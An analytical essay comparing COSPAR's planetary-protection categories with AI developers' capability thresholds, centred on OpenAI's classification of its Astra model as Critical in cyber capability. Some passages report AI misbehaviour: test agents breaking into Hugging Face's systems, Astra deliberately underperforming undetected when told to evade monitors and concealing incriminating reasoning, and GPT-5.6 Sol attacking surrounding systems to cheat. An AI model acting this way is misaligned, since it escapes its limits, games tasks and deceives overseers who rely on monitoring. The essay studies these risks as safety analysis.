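COSPAR's mission categories depend on both the target body and the type of encounter. For AI, the counterpart of encounter type is deployment, meaning who can use a model and what it can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on sealed computing environments. At every stage, the company judges the safeguards against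 both the model's capabilities and its access.

A model in research resembles a Mars orbiter, whose team plans no contact with the planet. OpenAI planned no contact with outside systems when it tested its agents (models that act on their own through software tools) in July 2026, but the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The High level gives too little protection against such an accident because it ties most safeguards to release, but the Critical level covers it.

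The match between capability and target body is much weaker. The scientific interest of Mars doesn't depend on what is sent there, whereas capability is a property of what a developer builds. In that respect, capability is closer to the number of microbes on a spacecraft. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, so the results show what a model could do without that safeguard. Viking's engineers similarly counted spores before the final heat sterilization.

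The planet is better compared to the world in which people use the model, including that world's software, laboratories and police. Spores that can do no biological harm on the Moon might spread on Europa, and skill at finding software flaws is more dangerous where nobody installs security updates. COSPAR can allow a dirty spacecraft to go to a dead world, but AI developers release all their models into the same world, so they cannot use the target to separate harmless releases from dangerous ones.

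A space project chooses its target years before launch, so it can design the spacecraft for the right mission category. But an AI developer cannot be sure of a model's capability level until there is a model to test, and by then the model may already need safeguards that nobody has built.

The AI Act uses both of COSPAR's inputs but mostly keeps them separate. Its high-risk classes are based mainly on how a system is used, while its rule for general-purpose models is based mainly on capability rather than on any one customer's use. Separating the inputs makes each scheme easier to apply, but a danger that arises only when a particular model is put to a particular use may not fit clearly into either.

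### Measures that outsiders can check

The European threshold for training computation is the kind of "hard" number that Barengoltz and colleagues wanted, because a developer can estimate the computation from records of its hardware and training time, often before training ends.

Like a spore count, the legal computation threshold is only a proxy. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a developer could produce a model as capable as one at the threshold with about 6 × 10^23 operations, a sixteenth of the legal figure. The Commission can change the threshold or designate such a model individually, but someone first has to notice that less computation now produces the same ability.

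In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more direct measure of capability. It wants the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, based on perplexity and other tests, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

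Perplexity may follow capability more closely than computation does, but it is harder to verify. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity values hard to compare between laboratories. These values also don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its values, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from internal code.

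### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this view the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

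The possibility that Astra had reached the level was enough for OpenAI to take costly precautions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may" have reached it, but by then the company required its strictest security for all work involving the model. If monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

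OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classified Astra as Critical, the company's first model at that level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's evidence included a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, on which Astra scored 100 percent. However, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In experts' tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a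 well-defended operating system.

These results are strong evidence of dangerous skill, but the definition requires success against "many" important systems, or new kinds of attack from start to finish. Results on a browser, an operating system and some related software do not strictly prove either. OpenAI had to judge whether the skill would carry over to other targets, and it chose the stricter class.

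Anthropic, a rival developer, had acted on a similar doubt in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

COSPAR resolves doubt in the same direction for returned samples and large icy worlds.

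A rule of this kind still depends on a probability threshold, because someone has to decide how small a chance they can ignore. Suppose that extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if the model is Critical. They are worth the cost if the chance that it is Critical exceeds 1 percent. If the possible loss is $100 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. Two officials could therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about whether they had "ruled out" a level. OpenAI has not published a figure for how small the chance must be.

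The classification also came before the rules for the class were complete. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this met the requirement to halt depends on when those controls reached a Critical standard, and on whether the requirement applies to a model that only might be Critical.

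### The argument for classes

Applied to AI, the argument for replacing probabilities with categories has three premises:

1. Nobody can know the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe.
2. Classes need only a ranking of concern.
3. Developers can tie safeguards to classes.

If all three are true, developers can choose safeguards without estimating the probability.

The first premise, that the probability is unknown, is true of the whole catastrophe but not of every step towards it, since researchers can test some steps. It also favours classes only if people can measure the properties that determine a system's class, which OpenAI has found difficult. The company sets High and Critical levels only for capabilities that can be measured. In 2025 it moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information.

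OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, likewise gives no levels for harmful manipulation of people. The company thinks it can manage that risk better by monitoring models after release. An unmeasured danger can therefore lack a threshold, whereas COSPAR by default puts a poorly known icy world in a strict category.

Experts can agree that one model is more worrying than another without agreeing on any probability. But safeguards are required once a model crosses a threshold, and ranking the models does not show where to set it. OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology illustrate the problem.

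| What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Provisional cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus package DNA | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How viruses of bacteria and their hosts will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra did not reach any of the four cut-offs. OpenAI chose the last three partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and says they were difficult to set. The tests also measure the real danger only indirectly. Nobody knows whether a model that scores 0.60 on the protein test could help design a dangerous virus, or whether one that scores 0.50 could not. The experts avoided estimating the probability of an attack, but they still had to guess which score should cause concern.

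Models at the same capability level can also pose very different risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level in biology could mean that a model enables 0.01 percent of beginners to make a weapon, or all of them. If 1,000 beginners tried, an average of 0.1 would succeed in the first case and all 1,000 in the second. COSPAR's spore limit is similarly compatible with very different values of Pg.

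COSPAR can tie a Mars lander's category to a maximum number of spores, and a technician can check whether the lander meets it. For its capability levels, OpenAI gives examples of safeguards rather than a fixed list, and its advisory group has to decide whether the chosen ones "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group receives an assessment of the remaining risk, which includes how likely severe harm is. The process therefore still involves an estimate of probability, usually in words, which the levels were supposed to avoid.

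OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The requests were deliberately hard, and the figures exclude other safeguards, such as filters. They show that one safeguard improved, but not how much risk OpenAI accepted when it released Astra.

Some safeguards also become less effective as models become more capable. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning that its models produce before they act. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Dry heat kills spores on a lander equally well whatever the mission's category, but an AI model's class can affect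 how well its safeguards work.

Developers can therefore use a class to decide when to stop and look for better safeguards, as happened with Astra, but a class cannot show that the safeguards are good enough. For that, developers need evidence about how the safeguards perform together against the particular model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves toward this by calling for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. COSPAR now accepts similar structured arguments for spacecraft.

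### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Companies can also use probabilities to help set capability thresholds. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that companies first set a limit on risk. For example, a company might decide that a model may raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by no more than a given number of percentage points. The company would use this limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions. Koessler and colleagues considered risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

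*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) later added safeguards to the scheme. It pairs each level of a danger indicator, such as a test score, with a required level of protection that should keep the risk within the chosen tolerance.

The calculation resembles finding a spore limit from a permitted probability of contamination. If R is the acceptable added chance of a severe attack in a year, the highest acceptable increase in an attacker's chance of success is

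u = R / (A × f × h),

where A is the number of attempts in a year, f the share that get past the developer's safeguards, and h the chance that a successful attempt causes severe harm. The table uses invented values, with R at 1 in 1,000 and h at 1 in 10.

| Attempts in a year | Share that get past safeguards | Highest acceptable increase in success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 percentage points |
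| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 percentage point |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 percentage points |

The threshold varies by a factor of 1,000, although the acceptable risk is the same in every row. The number of attempts is hard to know, as Pg was, because there is little or no experience of the event. Some of the resulting thresholds are also too small to test. In a trial like Hong and colleagues', detecting a rise in success from 6.6 to 6.7 percent would take more than 700,000 people in each group.

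The calculation is still useful for comparing safeguards with capability. In the second and third rows, making the safeguards ten times more effective allows the increase in success to be ten times larger, whatever the number of attempts. To do the calculation, a company must also state the risk it accepts, which a capability threshold alone does not require.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines probability estimates with categories. Under the code, developers estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words or numbers. They then have to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, leave a safety margin, and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code sets no acceptable probability, so each developer can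 choose a different level of risk, whereas COSPAR's limit of 10^-3 applied to every country.

OpenAI reports that it estimates severity and probability for three of its four kinds of systemic risk, and cites its "cannot rule out" rule as an example of a safety margin. But its tiers describe abilities in words. The third tier for cyberattacks repeats almost exactly the definition of Critical in the company's other framework. The document counts harm as severe from about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, while the other framework uses thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI had calculated the thresholds from a risk limit, such a large difference in harm would probably have changed them. It appears to have chosen the abilities first, much as COSPAR took its spore limits from Viking's record instead of deriving them from the contamination formula.

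### Rising capabilities

COSPAR adopted its categories after estimates of Pg had fallen, so a category that was out of date was likely to be too strict.

AI developers face the opposite trend, toward higher risk levels. In December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cyber capability, and seven months later it classified Astra as Critical. It has also retired two tests for the High level because recent models score too well for the results to be informative. An out-of-date classification of an AI model is therefore likely to be too lenient.

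The increase is uneven. On the test with the harmless virus, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, and on an older test of protein binding Astra did worse than its predecessor. Greater capability also does not always mean greater danger. OpenAI built a test in which models facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

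As AI models become more capable, the classes also become less useful for telling them apart. In the 1981 proposal for planetary protection, most missions were expected to need few controls, so a strict category identified the exceptions. If most leading AI models reach the Critical level, the label will no longer distinguish the more dangerous ones, and OpenAI's framework has no level above it. COSPAR dealt with a similar problem on a smaller scale by dividing Category IV into three subcategories.

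OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would add further thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. This partly answers the objection that safeguards weaken as capability grows, because how a model is treated would depend on whether an important safeguard still works.

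### Models that change

Mars in 2026 is nearly the same planet that Viking visited in 1976, so each mission adds to what scientists already know about it. They can move a body to another category when they learn more, as they did with Europa. A new AI model is a different object from earlier models, so although measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI design tests for Astra, they could not establish Astra's level.

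A single model can also change when users connect it to new tools or find better ways of instructing it, or when developers let customers retrain it. OpenAI therefore treats any set of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and reassesses the model when the conditions of its release change significantly. Spore counts are also lower bounds, but a spacecraft does not gain new abilities from better software written after launch.

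Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. If OpenAI finds that a model underperforms on purpose, it can look for a way to bring out the hidden ability or instead assign a cautious upper estimate of that ability. Planets don't change in response to being tested, although instruments can still give wrong readings.

NASA could not clean Galileo after discovering that Europa might be habitable, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model after release. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is the equivalent of launching a spacecraft, because anyone can then copy and alter them and the company loses most of this control.

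The rules for a model can also change because of what other developers do, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. Sagan and colleagues answered a similar argument about Zond 2 by saying that one lighted match does not entitle others to throw in more. Their answer applies at least as strongly to AI, because a second unprotected model gives attackers another tool even if the first is already available.
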